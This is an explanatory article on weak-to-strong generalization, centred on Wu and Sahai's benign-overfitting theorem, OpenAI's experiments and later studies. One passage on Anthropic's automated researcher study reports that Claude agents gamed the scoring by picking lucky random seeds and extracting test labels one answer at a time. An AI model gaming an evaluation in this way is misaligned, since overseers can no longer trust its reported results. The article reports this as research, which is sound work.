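# Anant Sahai on weak-to-strong generalization and benign overfitting

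## Anant Sahai and OpenAI's question about weak supervision

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a strong model (the student), trained on imperfect labels from a weaker model (the teacher), performs better than the teacher. Anant Sahai, a professor of electrical engineering and computer sciences at the University of California, Berkeley, came to the subject from information theory and wireless communication. His main contribution to it is a theorem he proved with his student David X. Wu in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (2025), which they first presented at a workshop in 2024. The theorem shows that, in a simplified linear model, a student can become almost perfectly accurate even when its only labels come from a teacher that is barely more accurate than random guessing.

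In December 2023, the AI company OpenAI posed the question behind the theorem: can a model learn to do better than the supervisor whose labels it learns from? The question was practical for OpenAI because developers steer language models largely by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the highly rated kind more likely. This works as long as the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. They may not be able to when a model that programs better than they do writes a million lines of intricate code, and in that case they are the weak supervisors.

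The answer is not obviously yes, because training pushes the student to reproduce the teacher's labels, including the wrong ones. The hope is that the student already knows enough to need the labels only to identify the task, not to learn it from scratch. For example, a large model that can write complicated code presumably has some internal grasp of whether the code does what the user wanted.

### The experiment of 2023

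In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) replaced the human supervisor with a small language model, the teacher. They first finetuned the teacher (trained it further for one particular task) on true labels. They then had it label a fresh set of examples, producing pseudolabels, which are labels that one model produces and another model's training treats as true. Next they finetuned a large model on the pseudolabels. Finally, they finetuned the same large model on true labels to measure how well it could do under good supervision, and called that score the strong ceiling.

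Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

Suppose the teacher is right on 60% of test questions and the large model reaches 90% when trained on true labels. A student that reaches 75% after training on the teacher's pseudolabels has closed 15 of the 30 points, so its PGR is 0.5. The PGR would be 0 if the student only matched its teacher and 1 if it reached 90%.

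The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much computing to pretrain as the smallest. Students beat their teachers in nearly every pairing, but by very uneven margins. They did best on 22 language datasets, which Burns and colleagues had turned into yes-or-no questions about such things as sentiment, ethics and common sense. On these, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap under a teacher at the level of GPT-2, a model from 2019. In chess puzzles, where the model had to name the best move, PGR was close to zero for the smallest teachers and passed 40% only when teacher and student were close in size. Students did worst at reward modeling, which means predicting which of two chatbot answers people will prefer, and usually recovered about a tenth of the gap. This task is the closest to the original worry, since a reward model stands in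 for the human rater in reinforcement learning.

Burns and colleagues then changed the training, most successfully by adding a confidence loss. This is an extra term in the quantity that training minimizes, and it rewards the student for keeping its own predictions even where they contradict the teacher's. For the smallest teacher and the largest student, it raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. When the two models were close in size, it helped little or did harm. OpenAI conceded in its announcement, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), that the method did not work on ChatGPT preference data. For chess, the researchers improved results by using a chain of models of increasing size, in which each labeled data for the next. For reward modeling, a round of ordinary text prediction on the chatbot conversations, without the human preferences, raised PGR by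 10 to 20 points.

Any explanation of weak-to-strong generalization has to account for when a student copies its teacher's errors. Burns and colleagues reasoned that a student with unlimited pseudolabels should end up imitating its teacher perfectly, which means a PGR of zero. They did see signs of this in their experiments. Where the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell, well before training had completed one pass through the data. But larger students agreed with their teachers' errors less often than smaller students did, even though a larger model has more capacity to copy them.

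Burns and colleagues named two ways in which the small model differs from a human supervisor, and both could make their results look better than the real case would. First, future models will have been trained on an enormous amount of human writing and will probably be very good at predicting what a person would say, including human errors. GPT-4 had no comparable training in predicting a GPT-2-level model, so its teacher's mistakes may have been unusually hard for it to imitate. In initial experiments with different kinds of teacher error, the student under plain training generalized better when the errors were harder to imitate, which fits the worry about future models, but the confidence loss could help even when the errors were easy to imitate. Second, the pretraining text already contained human-level answers to many of the test tasks, perhaps in forum posts about the same science questions,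 whereas nobody will have written down the superhuman answers. As a partial check on this, they used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to teach a vision model pretrained without any class labels, and the student still did much better than AlexNet.

### What later experiments found

By 2026, AI models were doing research on the same test. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a paper by Wen, Qiu and colleagues from the AI company Anthropic, the teacher was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters and the student a Qwen model with four billion. The main task was again to predict which chatbot answer people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working in parallel and sharing findings on a forum, reached 0.97 after five days and about $18,000 of computing. Jan Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner,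 who had worked on the OpenAI experiment, were co-authors.

The number needs some care because the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. They used this freedom to pick lucky random seeds and even to extract individual test labels by changing one answer at a time. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught. The methods also went beyond plain training on pseudolabels. Some drew heavily on the student's own judgments from before training, so a high PGR here is only partly evidence of what a student learns from its teacher. Transfer to other tasks is a better test. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), published in April, reports that the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code. The second-best reached 0.75 on mathematics but reduced performance on code.

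Anthropic also tried one of the agents' ideas on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, using its production training system. The gain was half a point, within the noise. Anthropic calls the idea the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78 on the small models, which would leave the 0.97 method untested at that scale. They attribute the failure to the large model's preferences between two answers, which were too weak on the production data to correct the labels. Their way of eliciting those preferences may have been too crude.

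A high PGR on one dataset also may not carry over to another. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on one set of human preferences and tested them on similar sets with different prompts and annotators. A Qwen student trained in the plain way on Anthropic's harmlessness data beat its teacher by 1.48 percentage points on that data but by only 0.52 on another harmlessness set. In another case, the confidence loss produced a PGR of 1,537% on the training dataset and a slightly negative transfer score elsewhere. PGR can get this large when the teacher and ceiling have almost the same score, because its denominator is then close to zero, so it is hard to interpret without the underlying accuracies. As a partial remedy, Le and colleagues propose penalizing the student when its internal representations drift far from those it had before finetuning.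 This method was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons, but one student trained with it still scored 2.61 points below its teacher on unfamiliar data.

Other work is more encouraging about reasoning tasks. In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a student trained by a small expert only on mathematics improved from 38.9 to 56.5 on a test of difficult science questions, where the expert scored 51.8. Still, *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (September 2026) reports that the gap is typically recovered only in part.

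### Sahai's path to the problem

None of this explains why a student should outperform its teacher, or predicts when it will. Burns and colleagues acknowledged this, and called for an understanding of when and why their methods work before anyone relied on them in high-stakes settings. OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* announced a $10 million program, in partnership with Eric Schmidt, to fund such work by academic laboratories, nonprofits and individuals, with awards of $100,000 to $2 million. "Superalignment" was the company's word for aligning AI systems much smarter than people. Wu and Sahai acknowledge a Superalignment grant in their paper.

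The team of that name no longer existed when they presented it. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI in May 2024, and Leike complained publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as Axios reported in *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). OpenAI said it was integrating the work more deeply with its other research. According to Fortune (2024), the company told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them.

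Sahai's earlier career had little to do with language models. He took his first degree at Berkeley in 1994 and wrote his doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology under Sanjoy Mitter. Academic Tree's *Anant Sahai* lists the thesis as "Anytime information theory" (2001). The title refers to messages that a receiver can decode more reliably the longer it waits, as is needed to control an unstable system over a noisy link. He spent 2001 at Enuvis, a startup working to detect GPS signals, such as those inside city buildings, that were too faint for ordinary receivers, and joined the Berkeley faculty in 2002. CITRIS's *Professor Anant Sahai*, a profile from a University of California research institute, lists his interests as information theory, decentralized control, wireless communication and machine learning. Much of his wireless work deals with how radios can share spectrum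 and how to enforce the rules for sharing it; one 2014 paper argues for "spectrum jails".

His papers on learning theory, which ML Anthology's *Sahai, Anant* lists from 2021 onward, examine when a model that has fitted noisy data exactly can still classify new data correctly. The theorem with Wu grew out of them. His group now also studies transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. Daniels, a doctoral student whom Sahai advises with Gireeja Ranade, studies how transformers learn to memorize facts, recall associations and pick up a task from examples in the prompt. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, a paper of Sahai's from July 2025, belongs to the same line of research. Sahai has made no known public statement about AI risk.

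### The ideas the proof needs

In the mathematics, a feature is a number computed from an input. Each layer of a language model turns a sentence into a long list of numbers, any of which can serve as a feature. Pretraining determines which features a model computes. In Wu and Sahai's account of the OpenAI experiment, the teacher uses the features of a GPT-2-level model and the student uses those of GPT-4.

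A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a coefficient, adds up the results and outputs yes if the total is positive. With features 2 and −1 and coefficients 0.5 and 3, the total is 1 − 3 = −2, so the output is no. Training finds the coefficients. A linear classifier is much simpler than a whole language model, but it can still be fairly accurate. On a subset of the language tasks, Burns and colleagues used true labels to train linear classifiers on the last layer of the strong model and got an average accuracy of 72%, compared with 82% when they finetuned the entire model.

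Features also give the data a shape. We can plot each pupil in a school class as a point, with physics marks on one axis and chemistry marks on the other. Pupils who do well in one subject tend to do well in the other, so the points spread out along the diagonal from low marks in both to high marks in both, and much less across it. Variance measures this spread along a given direction, as the average squared distance of the points from their mean in that direction. Here it is large along the diagonal and small across it. With thousands of features there are thousands of directions, and most of the variance may lie in a few of them.

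A model is overparameterized when it has more adjustable parameters than training examples. For a linear classifier with 1,000 features and 50 training examples, infinitely many choices of its 1,000 coefficients will almost always fit all 50 labels exactly. Fitting every label exactly is called interpolation. If the labels are pseudolabels and the teacher got 20 of the 50 wrong, an interpolating student reproduces all 20 mistakes on its training data. Despite these mistakes, the student may still classify new examples well, depending on which exact fit the training procedure selects and how the data's variance is distributed across directions.

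## How a model can fit noise and still predict well

Statistics textbooks have long presented an exact fit to noisy data as a mistake. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, quote one that calls such fits "unlikely to predict future data well at all". The usual reasoning is that a model flexible enough to match every error in its training labels will carry those errors over to new examples. Linear regression, which predicts a number instead of choosing yes or no, partly supports this reasoning, because its error on new data climbs steeply as the number of features approaches the number of training examples.

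Deep networks did not follow the rule. The networks with the best results on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 images, had at least 1.5 million parameters, enough to memorize random labels. When researchers corrupted some of the labels in an image dataset and trained networks to fit them perfectly, the networks still predicted the labels of new images fairly well. Sahai's group looked for the same effect in linear models, where one can calculate the effect of each error.

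### Which exact fit training finds

Of the infinitely many exact fits open to an overparameterized linear model, training picks a particular one. Write X for the table of training data, with a row for each of the n examples and a column for each of the d features. Write y for the list of labels and f for the coefficients. Minimum-norm interpolation picks the f with the smallest sum of squares among all those that satisfy Xf = y. The solution is

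f = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y.

Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, reaches this same f if it starts from zero and minimizes the squared error. Each step adds multiples of the training examples' feature vectors to the coefficients, so the coefficients are always a weighted sum of those vectors. The coefficients of any other exact fit differ from these by a vector perpendicular to every training example's feature vector. By Pythagoras, adding that vector makes the coefficient vector longer.

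A case with one training example shows how the rule chooses among exact fits. Suppose the two features have values 3 and 1 and the label is 1. Coefficients of 0 and 1 fit exactly, as do 1/3 and 0, but of all the exact fits, 0.3 and 0.1 have the smallest sum of squares. The larger feature then contributes 0.9 to the total and the smaller one 0.1. Each contribution is proportional to the square of the feature's size, so a direction along which the data vary widely contributes most of the fitted label.

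### Where the noise goes

Muthukumar, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2019), in *Harmless interpolation of noisy data in regression*, explained the effect with an idea from signal processing. A fast fan can seem to stand still under a strobe light because it looks the same at every flash. Similarly, waves of different frequencies can have the same values at n regularly spaced points but differ between them. Engineers call such waves aliases. If the features are d waves and the training points are regularly spaced, each wave belongs to a group of d/n waves that have the same values at all n training points.

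Suppose there are 100 examples and 10,000 waves, so that each group has 100 members. To fit a noise term of size 1, minimum-norm interpolation gives each wave in the group a coefficient of 1/100. At the training points the contributions add up to 1, so the fit is exact. At new points the waves largely cancel, which leaves an expected squared error of 100 × (1/100)² = 1/100. In general, with n examples and d features, fitting noise of variance σ² adds about σ²n/d to the expected squared error. Muthukumar and colleagues proved that, for Gaussian (bell-curve) features, no exact fit can reduce this error to a smaller order of magnitude, even if it is chosen with full knowledge of the true function. The error approaches zero only if the number of features grows faster than the number of examples. With a constant ten features per example, it stays at a fixed fraction of the noise variance however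 much data there is.

The signal is diluted in the same way. If all features have equal variance, the true one keeps only n/d of its coefficient and the predictions shrink toward zero. The fit keeps more of the signal if the true feature lies in a favored direction, one of the few along which the data vary most. Suppose the true feature has variance 900 and has 8,100 aliases with variance 1 each. The fit divides the signal in proportion to variance, so the true feature keeps 900/9,000 = 0.1 of it, a fraction called the survival. Each alias receives 1/9,000, and their combined effect on a new example has a standard deviation of √8,100/9,000 = 0.01, which is called the contamination. If the true feature also had variance 1, its survival would be about 0.0001.

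Favoring can also be too strong. If the weak directions carry too little variance, they no longer absorb the noise, which then ends up in the predictions.

Bartlett and colleagues found the same balance independently with the theory of random matrices, and the phenomenon took the name benign overfitting from their paper. Their theorem covers any pattern of variances and any number of examples. It sets aside the k directions with the largest variance, where a threshold rule fixes k, and measures the rest by

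R = (sum of the remaining variances)² / (sum of their squares),

which is simply the number of remaining directions if their variances are equal. Up to constant factors, the noise adds σ²(k/n + n/R) to the squared error. With 1,000 examples, 10 strong directions and a million equal weak ones, that is 0.01 + 0.001, or about 1% of the noise variance. Overfitting is therefore benign only if the weak directions far outnumber the examples.

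These results have limits even for regression. They assume the target is a linear function of the features plus noise. *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* (2022) shows that without this assumption, the minimum-norm fit generally predicts worse than the best linear predictor, even when the variances are ideal. Favoring a direction more strongly also doesn't always reduce the error. In *Risk Phase Transitions in Spiked Regression*, Li and Sonthalia (2025) studied data with one strong direction and found that strengthening it could make the squared error grow without limit before overfitting became benign. In their model, the target varies more as the direction gets stronger, so the fit can lose a smaller fraction of the signal and still make a larger absolute error.

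### A model with two levels of variance

To find where the balance tips, Muthukumar, Narang and colleagues (2020), in *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes*, used a deliberately simple family of datasets, the bi-level ensemble. Three exponents tie its dimensions to the number of examples n:

- d = n^p features, with p greater than 1
- s = n^r favored directions, with r less than 1
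- a = n^(−q), the share of the total variance that lies in the favored directions

The total variance is d, so each favored direction has variance ad/s, which equals n^(p−q−r). Every other direction has variance (1 − a)d/(d − s), which is close to 1. Raising q or r lowers the variance of each favored direction, and the sum q + r matters most.

The features are Gaussian and independent of one another. Independence is a strong assumption, and according to *Harmless interpolation in regression and classification with structured features* (2021), the best guarantees of harmless interpolation depended on it. The labels are 1-sparse, meaning they depend on a single favored direction. This second assumption is less restrictive than it seems. If the label depends on a mixture of several favored directions, the axes can be rotated so that one points along the mixture, without changing the variances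 or the minimum-norm solution.

### Why classification is easier than regression

For a yes-or-no question, let U be the true feature of a new example, scaled to variance 1, so that the correct answer is the sign of U. The trained model's score is

survival × U + contamination × V,

where V collects everything unrelated to the answer and is an independent Gaussian variable of variance 1. The model is right when its score has the same sign as U. Dividing the score by U turns this condition into V/U > −survival/contamination. The ratio of two independent Gaussian variables follows a known law, the Cauchy distribution, for which the probability of a value below x is 1/2 + arctan(x)/π. Hence

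accuracy = 1/2 + arctan(survival/contamination)/π.

A ratio of 0 gives 50%, a ratio of 1 gives 75%, and a ratio of 10 gives 96.8%.

In regression the squared error is (1 − survival)² + contamination², in units where always predicting zero gives an error of 1. A low error needs survival near 1 as well as contamination near 0. With the survival of 0.1 and contamination of 0.01 from the earlier example, the error is 0.81, hardly better than predicting zero. A classifier with the same two values is right 96.8% of the time, because it uses only the sign of the model's score, and making the score ten times too small does not change its sign.

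A rough calculation shows where each task stops working. Each favored direction competes with aliases whose variances add up to about d/n, or n^(p−1). Its survival is close to 1 if its variance, n^(p−q−r), is much larger than that total, which happens when q + r < 1. Beyond that point, survival shrinks like n^(1−q−r). Contamination from the weak directions shrinks like n^((1−p)/2), so the ratio of survival to contamination grows as long as q + r < (p + 1)/2. Muthukumar and colleagues proved that these boundaries are exact as n goes to infinity. The table gives three cases with p = 2 and r = 1/2, where the boundaries for q + r are 1 and 1.5. The variances are for 10,000 examples, which means 100 million features and 100 favored directions.

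| q | Variance of a favored direction | q + r | Regression | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 100,000 | 0.75 | error tends to 0 | error tends to 0 |
| 3/4 | 1,000 | 1.25 | no better than predicting zero | error tends to 0 |
| 5/4 | 10 | 1.75 | no better than predicting zero | no better than a coin toss |

Adding weak directions widens the middle regime, because a larger p raises the boundary for classification but does not change the boundary for regression.

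The proof needed more than the regression results because a yes-or-no label is not a linear function of the features. For a linear model, even a perfectly clean label amounts to signal plus an error that depends on the features. This error is mild. Replacing numbers by their signs multiplies survival by √(2/π), about 0.8, a loss that radio engineers already knew from receivers that record only the sign of a signal. If each label also flips at random with probability ν, survival falls by a further factor of 1 − 2ν. When 40% of the labels are wrong, survival is a fifth of what it would be with clean labels, but a constant factor does not stop a ratio from growing with n. The boundaries therefore stay the same for any ν below one half, although the model may need far more data to get close to the limit. The calculation assumes that the flips are random, which a weak teacher's mistakes are not.

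The result also applies to losses other than squared error. With enough weak directions, minimum-norm interpolation coincides with the support vector machine, the linear classifier that separates the two classes by the widest possible margin. Gradient descent on the logistic loss, which is more commonly used for classification, converges to that same classifier. Much less is known outside such simplified settings, and *Benign Overfitting and the Geometry of the Ridge Regression Solution* (2025) still describes the theory for linear classification as far less developed than the theory for regression.

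### Many classes

Practical classifiers often choose among hundreds of classes, and larger datasets tend to have more classes. Subramanian, Arya and Sahai (2022), in *Generalization for Multiclass Classification with Overparameterized Linear Models*, let the number of classes k grow as n^t. Each class has its own favored feature, and the correct class is the one whose feature is largest. The model learns a separate score for each class by minimum-norm interpolation of labels that are 1 for members and 0 for non-members, shifted to average zero. It predicts the class with the highest score.

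With n examples and k classes, only about n/k examples belong to any one class. For 10,000 examples and 100 classes, that is about 100 each. Fewer positive labels line up with the true feature, so survival drops by a factor of k, in this case 100. Contamination depends on the square root of the labels' total energy, so it drops only by a factor of √k, or 10. The ratio of survival to contamination is therefore ten times worse than in the yes-or-no task. Subramanian and colleagues showed that k times as many examples, with the features and their variances unchanged, make up for the loss. They also had to show that the gap between the largest and second-largest feature is rarely too small, because the true class must outscore every other class.

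They proved that the error tends to zero when q + r > 1 and t is below all of r, 1 − r, p + 1 − 2(q + r), p − 2 and 2q + r − 2. They suspected that the last two conditions came from their method of proof, and conjectured that the other conditions mark the exact boundary, with the error tending to 100% beyond it. In the middle row of the table, the conjecture allows any t below 1/2, or up to about √n classes, but the theorem does not apply because the last two conditions both require t to be below 0.

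Wu and Sahai (2023), in *Precise Asymptotic Generalization for Multiclass Classification with Overparameterized Linear Models*, proved the conjecture. When q + r > 1, the model succeeds if

t < min(1 − r, p + 1 − 2(q + r))

and fails if t is above that value, with accuracy close to that of random guessing. (The ensemble already requires t to be less than r.) The bound 1 − r reflects contamination from the other favored directions. Loosely, the model has to learn n^t × n^r quantities from n examples, and it runs short of data once t + r exceeds 1. The bound p + 1 − 2(q + r) reflects contamination from the weak directions. Wu and Sahai also covered the case q + r < 1, where regression works and the second bound becomes p − 1.

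Survival and contamination are both computed from sums of a feature's values multiplied by the labels, and the proof has to show that these sums stay close to their averages. The standard tool is the Hanson–Wright inequality, which limits how far such sums are likely to stray. Its bound is too loose here because it doesn't use the fact that nearly all the labels of a given class are zero, or almost zero after the shift. Wu and Sahai proved a variant for such sparse labels, which reduces the typical deviation from about √n to about √(n/k). With 10,000 examples and 100 classes, the signal in the sum is around n/k = 100. The standard inequality allows deviations of about 100, enough to hide the signal, while the new one allows only about 10. The 2022 method had allowed about n/√k = 1,000 for part of the calculation, which led to the superfluous conditions.

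The exact boundary unexpectedly implies that a cruder classifier can do as well as minimum-norm interpolation, or better. This classifier sets each class's coefficients to the plain average of its positive training examples, which does not fit the labels exactly. For q + r > 1, it succeeds under the same conditions as interpolation. For q + r < 1, where interpolation is harmless even for regression, averaging can handle more classes than interpolation can.

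## The theorem on learning from a nearly useless teacher

Randomly flipped labels are a mild kind of error because they follow no pattern. A teacher computes its labels from features, so its mistakes follow a pattern that a student with the same features could learn. Wu and Sahai studied this harder case in the paper they posted in October 2024 and published at the ICLR conference in 2025. They kept the bi-level ensemble and minimum-norm interpolation, and applied them to both the teacher and the student.

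### The setup

Training has three steps:

1. The teacher fits n true yes-or-no labels exactly, using its own weak features.
2. The teacher labels m = n^u new examples, where u is greater than 1.
3. The student fits these m pseudolabels exactly, using strong features of the same examples. It never sees a true label.

Wu and Sahai wanted three things to hold at once as n grows: the teacher's accuracy falls to 50%, the student can fully represent the teacher's classifier, and the student's accuracy still rises to 100%. The second condition keeps the problem from being too easy, because if the student couldn't represent the teacher's mistakes, they would act like random noise.

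The student's strong features have exponents p, q and r, and the teacher's weak features have p_weak, q_weak and r_weak. The teacher's favored directions are all among the student's favored directions, and its other directions are all among the student's unfavored ones. The direction that determines the true label is favored for both. The student can therefore copy any teacher by rescaling its coefficients. The student may differ from the teacher in having more directions and in having the right ones more strongly favored.

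The paper has no worked example, so this section uses its own, which ignores constant factors and logarithms. The exponents (p, q, r) are (1.9, 0.9, 0.6) for the student and (1.3, 0.7, 0.5) for the teacher. With 1,000 true labels, they give the following sizes.

| | Features | Favored directions | Variance of a favored direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | about 7,900 | 32 | 2 |
| Student | about 500,000 | 63 | 16 |

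### What the theorem states

Write τ = p + 1 − 2(q + r) for the student, and τ_weak for the same expression with the teacher's exponents. The teacher's accuracy tends to 50% if τ_weak is negative. The theorem about the student assumes the two related feature sets, 1-sparse true labels and three inequalities:

- q_weak + r_weak > 1
- q + r > u
- u < (p + 1 + q + r − q_weak − r_weak)/2

The first two conditions put teacher and student in the regime where regression fails but classification may still work. For the student, the boundary is u instead of 1 because it has n^u labels. Wu and Sahai added the third condition for technical reasons, though they believe it is essentially tight. When success is possible, the third condition has no effect because the second is stricter.

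Under these assumptions, the student's accuracy tends to 100% if

u > q_weak + r_weak − min(1 − r, τ)

and to 50% if u is below that threshold.

In the example, τ and τ_weak are both −0.1. The threshold is 1.2 + 0.1 = 1.3, and the second inequality requires u to be below 1.5. With 1,000 true labels, that range is about 8,000 to 32,000 pseudolabels.

Because τ is negative, the student would also fail if trained on the teacher's n true labels, so its features alone do not make the task easy. It also could not find the favored directions from the unlabeled data, because principal component analysis, the standard method for finding directions of high variance, fails whenever q + r > u. The student succeeds only because it has many more labels than the teacher had, even though those labels are poor.

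Medvedev et al. (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, showed that in a different and broad class of models, a student cannot reach a small error by learning from a teacher slightly better than chance.

### Why many poor labels are enough

The first step of the proof is to work out what the teacher has learned. By the formulas for true labels, the survival of the true feature in the teacher's score is n^(1−1.2) = n^(−0.2), and the contamination is n^((1−1.3)/2) = n^(−0.15). The ratio of survival to contamination is n^(−0.05), which shrinks as n grows. The teacher's score therefore contains a small amount of the true feature and a larger amount of unrelated variation spread thinly over thousands of directions.

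The student's coefficient for each feature depends on the sum, over all m examples, of the feature's value times the pseudolabel. For the true feature, slightly more products are positive than negative, so the sum grows in proportion to m. For a feature unrelated to the pseudolabels, positive and negative products largely cancel, so the sum grows only like √m. With 100 times as many pseudolabels, survival is 100 times larger but contamination is only 10 times larger.

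The directions behind the teacher's mistakes influence the pseudolabels, so their sums also grow in proportion to m. But the student multiplies these sums by a variance of about 1, and the sum for the true feature by a variance of 16.

At u = 1.4, the teacher's pattern of mistakes adds contamination of order n^(−0.5) to the student's score. The student's hundreds of thousands of weak directions add much more by chance, of order n^(−0.25). So the student reproduces every wrong pseudolabel on its training data mostly through accidental features of those examples, and learns very little of the rule that produced the mistakes.

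With n^1.4 true labels, the survival in the student's score would be n^(1.4−1.5) = n^(−0.1). Using pseudolabels instead multiplies this by the strength of the teacher's trace, n^(−0.05), which leaves n^(−0.15). Contamination is n^(−0.25), so the ratio of survival to contamination is n^0.1, which grows with n.

Proving this argument rigorously required new mathematics. Earlier proofs about benign overfitting in classification all assumed 1-sparse labels, which depend on only one feature. The true labels here are 1-sparse, but the pseudolabels depend on every direction the teacher uses. The minimum-norm formula contains the inverse of the matrix XXᵀ, and the tools for bounding random sums work best when that matrix is independent of the labels. If the labels depend on one feature, a proof can remove that feature from the matrix and account for it separately. To handle many features, Wu and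 Sahai used the Woodbury formula, which expresses the inverse of a matrix as the inverse of a simpler one plus a correction. They then bounded the correction with the inequality for sparse labels from their 2023 paper.

### How slowly the limit arrives

The arctangent formula for classification accuracy turns these ratios into percentages.

| Model and labels | Ratio | Accuracy at n = 1,000 | Accuracy at n = 10^12 |
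|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, n true labels | n^(−0.05) | 70% | 58% |
| Student, n true labels | n^(−0.05) | 70% | 58% |
| Student, n^1.4 pseudolabels | n^0.1 | 85% | 98% |
| Student, n^1.4 true labels | n^0.15 | 89% | 99.5% |

The teacher becomes "like random guessing" in the limit, but it is still right 58% of the time after a trillion true labels. At that point the student would need more than 10^16 pseudolabels. The performance gap recovered is about 0.80 in the first column of accuracies and 0.96 in the second, and it tends to 1. Wu and Sahai give slow convergence as one reason experiments do not show a sudden jump from useless to perfect.

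Two of the exponents in the table differ from those printed in the paper. The first is in the accuracy with true labels. The paper's explicit formula has a ratio of n^τ, but the derivation in its appendix gives n^(τ/2) whenever τ is smaller than 1 − r, as it is here, so the table uses τ/2. This difference is minor because τ and τ/2 have the same sign, so the boundary between success and failure doesn't move.

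The second difference does affect a boundary. The theorem's threshold of 1.3 implies that the student's ratio at u = 1.4 is n^0.05, not n^0.1. The student's accuracy would then be about 80% at n = 1,000 and 92% at n = 10^12. The discrepancy appears to come from how the proof measures the teacher's trace of the true feature. Wu and Sahai measure it in the teacher's coefficient vector scaled to length 1, where the trace is n^(−0.1). But the teacher's labels depend on its score, which multiplies each coefficient by its feature, and the favored features are larger than the others. In the score, the trace is n^(−0.05), which also determines the teacher's accuracy.

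We can check which version is right by setting p_weak to 1.8 instead of 1.3. Then τ_weak is 0.4, and the teacher's accuracy tends to 100%. A student should therefore need hardly more of the teacher's labels than it would need true labels, and with true labels any u above 1.1 is enough. But the printed threshold does not contain p_weak, so it remains at 1.3.

Measuring the trace in the score lowers the threshold in the original example from 1.3 to 1.2. The theorem's guarantee of success still holds, because the printed condition is stricter. But its prediction of failure just below 1.3 looks too pessimistic.

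### The simulations

Wu and Sahai tested their predictions on artificial data with n = 50. They trained 8 teachers in each setting and 16 students per teacher, and measured accuracy on 100 new examples. The number of pseudolabels ranged from 50 to about 160, in five steps. The teacher's exponents were (1.4, 0.9, 0.5) in both settings in the paper's main text.

The theorem predicts success in the first setting, where the student's exponents of (2, 0.6, 0.6) gave each favored direction a variance of about 23. It predicts failure in the second, where exponents of (1.5, 0.6, 0.8) gave a variance of only about 1.5. Wu and Sahai report results that agreed with both predictions. The teacher stayed close to random guessing, the successful student improved with more pseudolabels, and a student trained on the same number of true labels did better than both of them.

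These runs support the general picture but not the exact position of the boundary. With 50 true labels, the change from failure to success is gradual. The simulations also cannot distinguish the two versions of the threshold, which coincide here because this teacher's favored directions have a variance of about 1, no larger than that of its other directions. The appendix presents an additional setting as a predicted failure, but the exponents printed under it, (2, 0.9, 0.4) for the student and (1.4, 0.9, 0.4) for the teacher, meet the theorem's conditions for success, most likely because of a misprint.

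Plain averaging of the positive examples, the cruder method from the multiclass results, did significantly better than interpolation in these small experiments. Averaging resembles the first few steps of gradient descent, whereas interpolation is what gradient descent eventually converges to. Wu and Sahai take the result as support for early stopping, the common practice of stopping training before the model has fitted all its labels. In this model, then, the student can still do well when it fits its labels exactly, but the exact fitting isn't the source of its advantage.

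### Several classes and richer labels

The theorem extends to multilabel classification, in which an example can belong to several classes at once, as when a photograph contains a dog, a car and a tree. The teacher answers yes or no for each class. Wu and Sahai treat these as separate problems and prove that the student succeeds under the same conditions as before.

The result has a surprising consequence for ordinary multiclass problems, where a true label names the one correct class and gives no information about how the others rank. With k classes, the scarcity of positive examples causes a loss of a factor of about √k, as in the earlier multiclass results. A weak teacher's yes-or-no answers for every class are noisier, but they avoid this loss because about half of them are positive.

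The difference can determine whether the student succeeds. Suppose the running example has n^0.4 classes, or about 16 when n is 1,000. With n^1.4 ordinary true labels, the student's ratio falls from n^0.15 to n^(−0.05), and the student fails. With the same number of weak multilabels, the ratio still grows with n, and the student can pick the class with the highest score. Wu and Sahai support this last step with an informal argument, not a full proof.

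They connect the finding to the common practice of training one model on another's scores for all classes instead of only its top choice. In a yes-or-no task, by contrast, replacing the teacher's answers with its scores would change only constant factors. The comparison is also between different kinds of label. In the yes-or-no theorem, whenever m pseudolabels are enough for the student, m true labels would be enough too.

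There is still no theorem for students trained on a weak teacher's single-class labels. The main difficulty is calculating what such a student learns on average. As a step toward such a theorem, Wu and Sahai sharpened their 2023 result for true labels. They showed that where the model fails, its accuracy is within a constant factor of 1/k, the accuracy of random guessing. The proof required a new bound on the probability that the largest of many correlated Gaussian variables is unusually small.

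### Can a model teach a copy of itself?

Wu and Sahai conclude that a student with exactly the teacher's features cannot improve on the teacher in this way. If the two sets of exponents are equal, the theorem allows a successful u only when τ is positive, and in that case the teacher already succeeds by itself. On this account, the student's advantage comes entirely from having better features.

This conclusion relies on the printed threshold, and correcting the threshold weakens the conclusion. If teacher and student both have exponents (1.35, 0.7, 0.5), the teacher's ratio is n^(−0.025), so the teacher fails. By the same rough calculation as before, a copy trained on n^1.15 of the teacher's pseudolabels has a ratio of n^0.025, so it succeeds, though slowly. The gain comes from fitting the additional examples, which multiplies each direction's weight by its variance once more and so strengthens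 the favored directions relative to the rest. Wu and Sahai mention earlier work that found a similar effect in self-distillation, where a model learns from its own outputs. But this exception covers only a narrow range of exponents.

### Why perfect accuracy needs 1-sparse labels

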